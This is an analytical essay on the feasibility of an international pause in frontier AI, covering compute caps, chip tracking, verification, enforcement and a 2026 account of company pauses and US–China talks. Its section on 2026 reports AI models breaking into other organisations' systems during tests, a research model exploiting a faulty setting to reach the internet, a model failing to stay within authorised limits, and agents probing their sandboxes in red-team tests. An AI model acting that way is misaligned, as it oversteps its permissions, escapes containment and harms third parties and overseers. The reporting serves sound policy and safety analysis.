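| Hardwired pause | Frontier training, and chips that make it possible | The United States, China and preferably others | About ten years |
| MIRI's draft | Training above a compute cap, and some research | Every country | Until the danger has passed, perhaps decades |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Development of superintelligence | Everyone | Scientific consensus and public support |
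| Sanders–Casar bill | Development of superintelligence | The United States | Permanently |

Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible, but his proposed slowdown would need some of the same tools, including agreed standards, inspectors and the power to block training. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks making the risk very low would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He therefore wants the United States to pause as soon as possible, use the time to seek a deal with China, and resume only if the talks fail.

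### Defining what is forbidden

Most proposals measure training in FLOP, the number of calculations that chips perform. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require inspectors to approve any run above 10^22. A developer could use at most 10^23 FLOP to retrain a model that existed before the agreement. These limits are stricter than a freeze, because developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. People could keep using those models, and officials could make exceptions for work such as self-driving cars and medicine.

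Compute is a crude measure of danger. MIRI would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Governments already use compute thresholds. California's frontier AI law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and the European Union presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk. Both laws impose duties on developers but don't forbid the training.

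Developers can also improve a model after its main training. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, points out that laws based on the scale of that training fit less well now that companies get better answers by letting a model reason for longer. A training cap doesn't limit how long anyone runs a model. Rules on training also come too late for a dangerous model that already exists. Governments then have to control its use, as *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) explains.

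A fixed cap on training compute also becomes less effective as methods improve. Suppose governments forbid training above 10^26 FLOP, and the compute needed to reach a given capability then falls to a third of its previous level each year. After three years, a developer could match the capability of a 10^26 FLOP model with only 10^26 / 3^3, or about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. If efficiency instead improves sixfold each year, the developer would need about 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP.

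| Yearly gain in efficiency | FLOP needed after 3 years | After 5 years | Time until 10^22 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 3.0 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 23 years |
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.1 × 10^23 | 8 years |
| 6 times | 4.6 × 10^23 | 1.3 × 10^22 | 5 years |

The last column shows when someone could reach the forbidden capability without MIRI's inspectors noticing, if nobody lowered the thresholds.

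The threefold figure comes from a study by Anson Ho and colleagues of language models released between 2012 and 2023. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, but the true period could be anywhere from five to fourteen months, which corresponds to a yearly gain of 1.8 to 5.3 times. A sixfold gain lies just outside that range, though the data end before companies introduced reasoning models. Hans Gundlach and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported in 2025 that most of the past gains appeared only in very large training runs, and that small models had improved much more slowly. If they are right, small computers will become dangerous later than the table suggests.

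A pause would slow these gains, because researchers often test new methods in large experiments, which the cap would forbid, and investors would have less reason to pay for the work. Nobody knows how low the rate would fall, so the 1.5 in the table is only an illustration. Progress also comes in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed about sevenfold, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

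This is why MIRI would restrict research as well as training, and would let officials lower the thresholds. In an emergency, officials could lower them immediately for thirty days, but the United States and China would both have to agree to keep them lower after that. Even so, *Is a pause enforceable?* suggests that every policy may have a breakdown point, at which dangerous training runs become too small to police.

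### Finding the chips

Under MIRI's draft, countries would have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into declared facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and need about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP. At that speed, a run of 10^24 FLOP would take two years and a run of 10^26 almost 200 years, so a single small cluster poses little threat until methods improve. Countries would update their lists every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction.

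A few companies make nearly all advanced chips, so governments could start counting new ones fairly easily. *The Closing Window* considers this much easier than tracing chips already sold. William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, and an author of the hardwired pause, is more optimistic about tracing those. He notes in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that businesses report expensive computers to the tax authorities to reduce their tax bills. But tax records won't reveal chips that a government is hiding or that smugglers have sold.

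Fithian also emphasises how large an operation cheating would require. He estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips over four to six months. But if the world had ten million comparable chips, inspectors could find 99% of them and still miss 100,000. A cheat would then have to gather the missing chips in one place and supply them with well over 100 megawatts of electricity, as much as a small city uses. Intelligence agencies would have a good chance of noticing, unless the cheat learned to train a model across many small sites.

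Officials who enforce export controls already do some of this work. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes visits to data centres as an established method and video inspections as relatively established. Surprise requests to return particular chips would be new, and a buyer who had secretly resold the chips could not comply. Governments could test such methods on exports first and later use them to check compliance with an international agreement.

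### Checking what the chips do

Once inspectors have found a data centre, they have to work out whether its chips are training a new model or running an existing one. In ordinary training, thousands of chips constantly exchange large amounts of data, while a chatbot can answer a question using far fewer chips. Inspectors could therefore measure the traffic between machines to detect training, or limit it to prevent training. The difference is less clear in reinforcement learning, where a model spends much of its training producing answers, as it does in normal use, and then learns from the results.

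*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for checking and enforcing an agreement. Their methods include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and devices on or beside the chips that record what the chips do. A developer might also give inspectors a cryptographic proof that it trained a model as declared. Inspectors and cameras are available now. The proofs and the tamper-proof devices for monitoring chips still need research, and a government would have to trust them even in a building owned by a rival. Until they are ready, MIRI expects inspectors to need continuing physical access to the chips.

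The hardwired pause would gradually remove this problem. The new chips could not efficiently perform some of the operations that training requires, and manufacturers could build an approved model permanently into the circuits. Barry Eichengreen, Fithian and Wesley Holliday explain in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* that such chips already exist but sell poorly, because each new generation of models makes them obsolete. A pause would make them a better investment. Governments would still have to monitor the old chips for years while factories produced enough of the new ones, and Fithian admits that the monitoring tools aren't ready.

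Research is harder to check than training, since someone can work out a better method with little more than a laptop. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines this problem but leaves open which research an agreement should forbid. MIRI thinks only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. It would rely on interviews, intelligence agencies and rewards for whistleblowers. Inspectors would also look for unfamiliar methods in the training runs the agreement allowed.

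AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes a more intrusive scheme. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the leading AI companies and could read, but not change, their messages, work logs and code. They could probably detect forbidden research at those companies, because large teams leave written records, but they would have no access to secret laboratories. They would also see their rivals' trade secrets, a risk both governments would have to accept.

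### Answering a violation

MIRI proposes that the United States and China run the agreement through a council that acts by consensus. Because either could block a decision, both would also rely on their own satellites and spies. Members would first respond to a violation with diplomacy and sanctions, and could eventually act to disrupt the project. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, wrote in 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. That threat might deter a small country, but making it against China or the United States would risk nuclear war. The most credible penalty between those two is that the other side would resume its own work.

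That penalty deters cheating only if the other side discovers the violation in time. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries that freeze the frontier while either may try to advance in secret. The agreement can last as long as the monitoring needed to prevent this costs no more than either country gains by cooperating. If the world's compute keeps growing, a secret project can reach the frozen frontier sooner, which leaves the other country less time to respond. In Gan's example, cooperation lasts until month 18.9. Verified, equal spending on safety research extends it to month 25.5, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8.

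These figures depend on the example's assumptions, but the reasoning helps explain why some people expect a pause to last two years and others ten. The hardwired pause would stop production of training chips and retire the old ones, so a cheat would have fewer each year. *We need a hardware moratorium now* prefers controls on chip production because a chip factory is much harder to hide than a data centre. MIRI's draft would let existing chips stay in use, and its drafters concede that a country could then break out quickly. They think rebuilding might take a decade or more if the world dismantled both the chips and the factories.

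### When to start and when to resume

Delaying a pause until AI is about as capable as a skilled human could make it harder to achieve, though some people favor waiting because such systems could help with safety research. Dickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, argues that companies would by then be earning far more from AI and would lobby harder against a pause. A system that could speed up safety research could also speed up forbidden research, and might let a few people do what now takes a large team. *AI Breakout Time* adds that the closer developers are to a dangerous system when they stop, the less time others will have to catch someone who continues.

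Dickens acknowledges that public support for a pause could grow if AI takes people's jobs. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) quotes an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. Waiting might therefore make a pause more popular but harder to enforce.

A pause also needs terms for ending it. MIRI suggests several, including years of demonstrated success in alignment research, expert agreement that the methods work, and a single development project under international supervision. The Statement on Superintelligence asks for consensus and public support but doesn't say who would decide whether they exist. Vague conditions could keep a pause going long after most experts considered it unnecessary, while a fixed date might arrive before anyone had solved alignment. Governments could instead agree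 to a fixed term and decide at the end whether to extend it, as the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty did after 25 years.

### Would AI leap ahead afterwards?

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that a pause could make AI more dangerous, an objection known as *compute overhang*. Chip designers would keep improving their products during the pause, and developers could use all the improvements at once when it ended. She noted that the computing power a buyer gets for a given price had been doubling every two and a half years, which would make it 16 times greater after ten years. Developers would then have less chance to find and correct mistakes in slightly stronger models before building much stronger ones.

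Over a short pause, better methods could add more to the overhang than better chips. In three years, chips would improve about 2.3 times at Belrose's rate, while methods improving threefold a year would become 27 times more efficient. A cap on training that did not restrict research could therefore produce the jump she feared. A pause that also restricted research and stopped the production of training chips would leave developers with much less to exploit when it ended. Governments could also raise the cap in small steps. Belrose doubted that politicians would manage such a careful exit, and the difficulty of agreeing on terms for resuming partly supports her doubt.

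She also warned that a pause would limit alignment researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4, and thought they had achieved little before they had capable models to study. This argument is weaker in 2026 than it was in 2023. Researchers now have far more capable models, which misbehave in ways that nobody fully understands, so they would have plenty to investigate during a pause.

### Would a pause need a police state?

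Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded Mechanize, argued in 2023 that an indefinite pause would probably fail without a worldwide police state. As chips and methods improved, more people could train a dangerous model, and governments would have to watch all of them.

Ordinary regulation has stifled whole fields. American regulators approved no new nuclear reactors between 1978 and 2012. They didn't have to search people's homes, because utilities stopped ordering reactors once they expected to lose money on them. Strict rules would similarly discourage investors from funding forbidden AI, and talented researchers would move to other work. But most such examples lasted no more than about fifty years. Barnett accepted that existing institutions might hold AI back for that long by gradually tightening the rules, but thought a thousand-year pause would need something more drastic.

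His objection therefore depends on how quickly a cap loses its effect. Inspectors can leave private citizens alone as long as dangerous training requires a huge data centre, but not if a home computer becomes sufficient. MIRI's drafters say that monitoring home computers would be morally undesirable and might be impossible, and they want to restrict research partly to avoid having to try. Restricting research would still seriously limit scientists' freedom, because officials would question them about their work and decide which ideas they may pursue.

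The drafters answer that the present course is more likely to lead to tyranny, because a company that built superintelligence could leave between one and ten people in control of it. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks superintelligence is near and its makers could control it. It is less persuasive to someone who expects AI to remain an ordinary technology and would therefore see the inspections as the main threat to liberty.

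### Countries that stay out

A country outside the agreement could continue the work, and developers in member countries might move there or rent its data centres. MIRI estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If only the United States and China stopped, the next country might take a couple of years to catch up.

But followers would have less to copy if the leaders slowed down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American work. It concludes that the United States could probably regulate its own companies without losing its lead. In Gan's model, the follower also gains less from the leader as the gap closes.

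This supports a delay of some months, but it doesn't show that one country could stop for a decade. A pause that long would require the members to control chips. ASML, the only supplier of the most advanced chip-making machines, depends on mirrors from a single German firm, Zeiss. The members could refuse to sell to any country that stayed out, and most countries then couldn't get chips for frontier training. The main exception is China, which Fithian says can build the second-best kind of machine, though it still needs foreign parts. He thinks imposing a pause on a superpower would be much harder than persuading it to agree. A boycott would also give China a stronger reason to make everything itself.

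### The cost of waiting

A pause would delay any benefits from the next models. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent one death in ten, each year of delay would result in roughly 6 million deaths that it could have prevented. With eight billion people alive, a one-year pause would have to reduce the chance of human extinction by about 0.08 percentage points to save as many lives on average. If AI would prevent nearly all deaths, as some of its most hopeful supporters expect, the required reduction would be 0.75 percentage points for a one-year pause and 7.5 for a ten-year pause.

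Someone who thinks extinction is fairly likely, and that researchers would use the time well, should therefore accept a short pause even if it means giving up a lot. A ten-year pause is harder to justify to someone who expects AI to cure most diseases soon and puts the risk of extinction at 2%. The calculation leaves out the other harms and benefits of AI. It also leaves out future generations, and counting them would make extinction far worse.

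Most proposals would also preserve some of AI's benefits. Doctors, programmers and scientists could keep using existing models and find new uses for them for years. Eichengreen and his co-authors suggest internationally governed "scientific preserves" where researchers could still use training chips. But shareholders and lenders who had financed rapid growth would lose money, and MIRI accepts that the United States would give up its technological lead.

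### Agreements that need less trust

Neither government has to trust the other before making an offer, because a treaty can take effect only after certain countries have joined, so that none is bound while its main rivals remain free. The Montreal Protocol required at least eleven members that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it covered, and it met this condition within about sixteen months. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has never come into force because it requires 44 named countries to ratify it and several have not. Requiring too many countries to join allows any one of them to block the agreement. An AI treaty could begin with the United States and China and put pressure on other countries later.

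The hardwired pause assumes that each country wants to stop only if it can confirm that the other has stopped too. Countries could start with steps that would do them little harm if the other side cheated, such as exchanging lists of large data centres, before they limit any training. MIRI proposes a staged approach of this kind. IFP, a think tank in Washington, recommends using the existing dialogue between the American and Chinese governments to prepare methods of verification. These methods would be useful even to people who oppose a pause today, because governments could not improvise them in an emergency.

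Companies could make similar pledges to one another, but Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that under American antitrust law, a court could treat a joint slowdown as an illegal agreement between competitors to restrict output. Existing legal exemptions give only partial protection, so Congress might have to create a new one. A law that imposed the same limit on every company would avoid the problem.

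Suspicion about motives is another obstacle. When Anthropic raised the idea of a pause in June 2026, Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that the company had reportedly filed to go public only days earlier. A conditional commitment helps because neither side has to judge whether the other is sincere. If the United States ratifies a treaty that takes effect only once China also ratifies it, and China refuses, American companies can carry on as before.

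## Have AI developers and governments slowed down when they had reason to?

To call a pause implausible is to predict how companies and governments will behave, and by the end of 2026 there were almost four years of evidence about their behaviour. In March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute organised an open letter calling for a pause. More than 1,100 people had signed when Fortune (2023) reported on it, including Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two smaller AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023) reports that Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, also signed. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign.

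The signatories asked for less than many people assumed. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the pause would have affected only the few companies able to train models larger than GPT-4. Other AI research could have continued, and existing products could have stayed on the market. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and they called on governments to impose one if the companies didn't act quickly. But they didn't explain how anyone would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that refused.

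No laboratory agreed to pause, and none had done so when the six months ran out in September 2023. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not start for some time, but he did not commit to a pause. In May Google announced that it was already training Gemini, which it later said outperformed GPT-4 on most tests. Musk launched xAI in July, less than four months after signing the letter. By September the letter had more than 30,000 signatures, according to the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023).

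This is only weak evidence for the inevitability argument. The companies turned down a request from outsiders when most of their leaders saw no immediate danger in slightly stronger models, and nobody had guaranteed any of them that its rivals would stop too. The episode shows that a public appeal was not enough, but not what a company would do if its own staff found something alarming.

### Promises with a way out

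For a while, AI companies promised to stop if their models became too dangerous. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to pause training if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds that each company would set for itself. The promise did not require a company to hold back until a model reached one of those thresholds.

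As models improved, the companies loosened their safety commitments. In April 2025 OpenAI said that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic went further in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped its pledge to pause. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

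This event fits the competition premise better than any other of the period. A company founded by people concerned about safety gave up its best-known safety promise because of its rivals. The timing makes it worse, since a pledge to stop is most useful when models are approaching the point where stopping might be necessary.

The American government was not asking anyone to slow down either. In late September President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported. Investment also kept growing. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on capital projects in 2026, 77% more than the year before, according to Tom's Hardware. Some of that money pays for serving customers, and companies must commit much of it long before they know what the next model can do. The spending is therefore better evidence of what investors expected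 than of how a laboratory would respond to bad news.

### What the companies stopped in 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both found that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests. Early evidence also suggested that OpenAI's next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability, the most serious in the company's own safety rules.

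OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes what the company paused after the July incident. OpenAI immediately suspended research runs in which its strongest models could execute code or use tools with internet access, though it restored some of this work fairly quickly. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release and put its largest planned run on hold. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) also reported. OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August and began releasing Astra on 3 September.

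The new safeguards may slow OpenAI more than the pause did, because they continue after the pause has ended. Other AI systems now monitor OpenAI's strongest models while they work, and OpenAI estimates that this adds about 20% to the computing used by the monitored work. With a fixed supply of chips, about 83% (1/1.2) of the computing would be left for the work itself. The lost 17% amounts to almost nine weeks of that work a year, though OpenAI says the overhead varies greatly from one task to another.

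A month later one of OpenAI's research models exploited a faulty setting to get some access to the internet. OpenAI responded by again suspending training, evaluation and tool use for its strongest models. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws, and that OpenAI fixed them and resumed training on 1 October. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. In October two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, described further weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had repaired the ones that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified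 the repairs.

In late September Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do.

Anthropic's first pause was narrower. In August it halted cybersecurity evaluations by outside groups, and for several weeks it stopped training models in the kinds of simulated environment it considered riskier. Its second pause was more unusual because no incident forced it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei's November essay, in which he writes that Anthropic had decided to require better alignment and security before training its next generation of models. It therefore postponed *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, by at least six weeks,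 from November to January.

UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of engineers from improving models to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 other employees. Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei admits they will make up for part of the delay. Anthropic also held back general release of some new models until it could detect misuse more reliably.

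| Who and when | Trigger | What stopped | What continued | How long | Did rivals follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Its agents' attack on other companies; signs of dangerous hacking ability | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release; the largest planned run | Smaller training runs and evaluations | Two weeks; the largest run until 28 August | Anthropic paused some training that month, but over its own incidents |
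| Anthropic, August 2026 | Its models' break-ins during tests | Outside cybersecurity evaluations; riskier training environments | Other training; sales | Several weeks | No matching pause |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | A research model's access to the internet | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Less capable models; public products | 11 days | No matching pause |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Poor results in internal tests | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Sales of GPT-6 Astra | No new date in the first reports | No matching delay |
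| Anthropic, November 2026 | A higher safety standard, with no incident | Pretraining of the next model; some general releases | Smaller research projects; sales of existing models | At least six weeks | Proposals for shared limits, but no matching delay |

### How much can one company give up?

These cases show that AI developers can sometimes pause despite competition. Two of the leading developers stopped valuable work without a government order, and at least one of them, Anthropic, stopped before anything had gone wrong. Anthropic had withdrawn its promise to pause only nine months earlier. The withdrawal removed any obligation to pause, but it turned out to be a poor guide to what the company would do.

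But the pauses were short, and Amodei's figures may explain why. He calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese developers. A six-week pause would use up about half of a three-month lead over an American rival, and between an eighth and a quarter of a 6-to-12-month lead over a Chinese one. On these numbers, a leading company can stop for weeks and remain competitive, but if it stopped alone for a year, it would probably fall behind its American and Chinese rivals.

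Anthropic has made larger sacrifices by delaying models. Amodei wrote in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably lost much of its several-month lead, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. In 2022 it held back the first version of Claude, partly because it feared starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and the race began anyway. A company acting alone can't prevent a race by limiting its own contribution to it.

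Investors tolerated the November delay better than the competition premise implies. Anthropic had disclosed the delay on 26 October in the document it filed before going public, listing it among the risks to its business and warning that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. Three weeks later, investors bought $81.3 billion of its shares, the largest initial sale of stock in history. The price rose by about 7% on the morning Amodei's essay appeared, though Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the shares that day. Investors might react very differently to a delay of a year.

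Tech Trenches also asks how anyone outside Anthropic could know that a pause had happened. Outsiders never saw the original schedule and won't know when training starts. Anthropic alone will judge whether its security has improved enough. Tech Trenches believes the company postponed something, because false statements to investors carry legal penalties. But rivals deciding whether to slow down would want better evidence, and they would want it during the pause.

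Most of the pauses also protected the company that made them. A developer can be sued if its models attack other businesses, and one with poor security can lose its most valuable secrets to thieves. Pausing to fix such problems is responsible, but it doesn't show that a company is willing to develop AI more slowly. The dangers that worry supporters of a long pause would fall mainly on people outside the company, who can't reward it for waiting. Anthropic's delay comes closest to what those supporters want, because alignment was one of its stated purposes.

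### Agreeing to slow down together

Many of the people who build these systems think one company can't do enough alone. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan, and Thinking Machines chief scientist John Schulman. They warned that automated AI research might speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They also said that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration".

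The signatories experience this competition every day and accept the competition premise, but they drew the opposite conclusion from it. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for slowing all frontier AI development at once. Senior staff probably found it easier to sign because the request was for the ability to pause rather than for a pause.

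Amodei named his essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, after the statement. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies coordinate their pace, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step unilaterally, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. None of them had accepted the open letter three and a half years earlier. Two days later, Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, cautioned that other forces were still pushing the industry to speed up.

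So far the companies have matched one another's statements much more closely than their delays. The promise to admit evaluators could eventually help rivals trust each other, but it doesn't slow anyone down by itself. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's proposals. Some of these models may have been nearly finished in September, so their release is weak evidence that the companies were insincere. Still, it is hard to find anything that one company postponed because another had.

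Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint from Axios, reports that Amodei published the second part of his essay on 30 November, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT, and that leaders of other laboratories spoke out within hours. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Each company would have to prove that its safeguards work before crossing the next limit. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global agreement to keep humans in control of AI. The article mentions no promise from OpenAI or Google DeepMind to match Anthropic's six weeks.

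Amodei thinks recruiting can spread responsible practices between AI companies. When someone joins Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates have done so, he says, rivals become much more interested in the practice. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz likes the method but thinks that Anthropic, by competing at the frontier, also encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence. He considers this a bad trade-off if even the industry's best safety practices are inadequate.

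Recruitment might still push companies to slow down. Axios reported in November that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believed their strongest internal models were no longer safe to release, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. Frontier companies depend on a small number of researchers who can easily find other jobs. If enough of them preferred to work for a company that paused, pausing would bring a competitive advantage as well as a disadvantage. Nobody has yet shown that this advantage is large enough to make up for a long delay.

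Anthropic is also testing a limited version of a rule it wants all developers to follow. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Safety research is exempt, and the company decides which research counts. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants Congress to require would set a developer back much further. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September and its next two models on 9 November, 48 days later, so the wait could last longer than the gap between models. A company that adopted such a wait alone would give its rivals a clear chance to get ahead, and Amodei concludes that only a law can make everyone comply.

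### What governments have required

The European Union has gone furthest. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the parts of the AI Act that cover general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. Losing access to Europe would hurt any developer, but these powers give the Commission little control over how fast an American or Chinese company trains its next model at home.

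American states have concentrated on disclosure. Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties. Neither state limits the pace of development. Their laws could still make restraint easier, because a company that has to report a dangerous incident can't carry on as usual without others finding out.

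The federal government has relied on voluntary promises. On 29 September six companies signed an accord at the White House to monitor their own models, hire outside auditors and have their boards review compliance. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December they each agreed to form an internal team and hire an auditor by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. The accord is not legally binding, and none of these commitments requires a company to delay a model.

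Members of Congress have proposed stronger measures. Representative Lieu's office has publicised an AI Kill Switch Act, and Representative Yassamin Ansari called in November for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. By the start of December, Congress had passed no new law in response to Amodei's appeal. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. He argued that large laboratories could afford the fixed costs of such rules, but the many businesses building small custom models could not. His objection is a good reason to exempt small models, but not a reason to reject a speed limit for the few companies at the frontier.

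No government has ordered frontier developers to slow down, so we don't know whether they would obey or whether the order would work. The absence of such laws is better evidence that the American government didn't want to restrain AI than that governments can't, though people sometimes cite it as proof that they can't. Trump's position shifted slightly during the autumn. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, quotes him saying in November that he was open to "reasonable" regulation, provided it did not destroy "trillions of dollars of value". He also repeated that whoever wins the race wins.

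### The United States and China

Cowen dismissed international cooperation in 2023, but by September 2026 the two governments that matter most, the United States and China, were at least discussing AI. Their officials talked about it during trade negotiations that month, according to Zhang (2026), in *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*. After Xi Jinping visited Washington a few days later, both governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a direct channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their separate statements, which are almost identical except that the Americans call the subject "super intelligence" and the Chinese call it AI. Both promised another exchange by the end of November.

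Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that neither government included this in a written statement. Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). It is less clear whether the officials' dialogue met as planned, since the major news agencies do not appear to have reported a separate session by early December.

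The understanding is a modest counterexample to the idea that rivals can't agree on anything. But both sides gave up very little, because few generals want to hand a major attack over to a machine, and neither government has to let the other check that it is complying. The understanding also places no limit on training. Bessent said it would not affect competition between the two countries and that the United States must stay ahead. Three days before the leaders met, the US government had tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports.

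## Does saying that AI is inevitable help to make it so?

When Bessent says that the United States must stay ahead in AI, he is describing American policy, but officials in Beijing may also take his words as a forecast of what American companies will build. If China responds by building faster, officials in Washington will feel they were right to worry.

Robert Merton, the sociologist who studied multiple discovery, called this kind of forecast a *self-fulfilling prophecy* in a 1948 essay. One of his examples was a sound bank whose depositors hear a rumour that it is about to fail. They all rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails because no bank keeps enough cash to pay everyone at once. On Merton's definition, the belief must be false at first and come true because people act on it. A rumour about a bank that is already insolvent doesn't meet this definition, because it only makes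 the bank fail sooner.

In the earlier game between two countries, a rumour could have the same effect. If both put the risk of catastrophe at 10%, each should hold back if it thinks the other is less than 53% likely to be building. If both governments read a report that puts this chance at 60%, both build, and the report looks accurate. If the figure had been 40%, both would have held back. But if they put the risk of catastrophe at only 3%, they build regardless of what they expect of each other, and the report makes no difference. Talk of inevitability therefore matters most among people who already fear superintelligence and would stop if they thought others would too.

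The belief can also come true more slowly. A government that considers a pause impossible has no reason to train inspectors, trace chips or pay for tamper-proof monitoring devices. If it changes its mind after a crisis, it won't be able to pause safely, because nobody will have prepared the means to check on its rivals.

### Where the idea comes from

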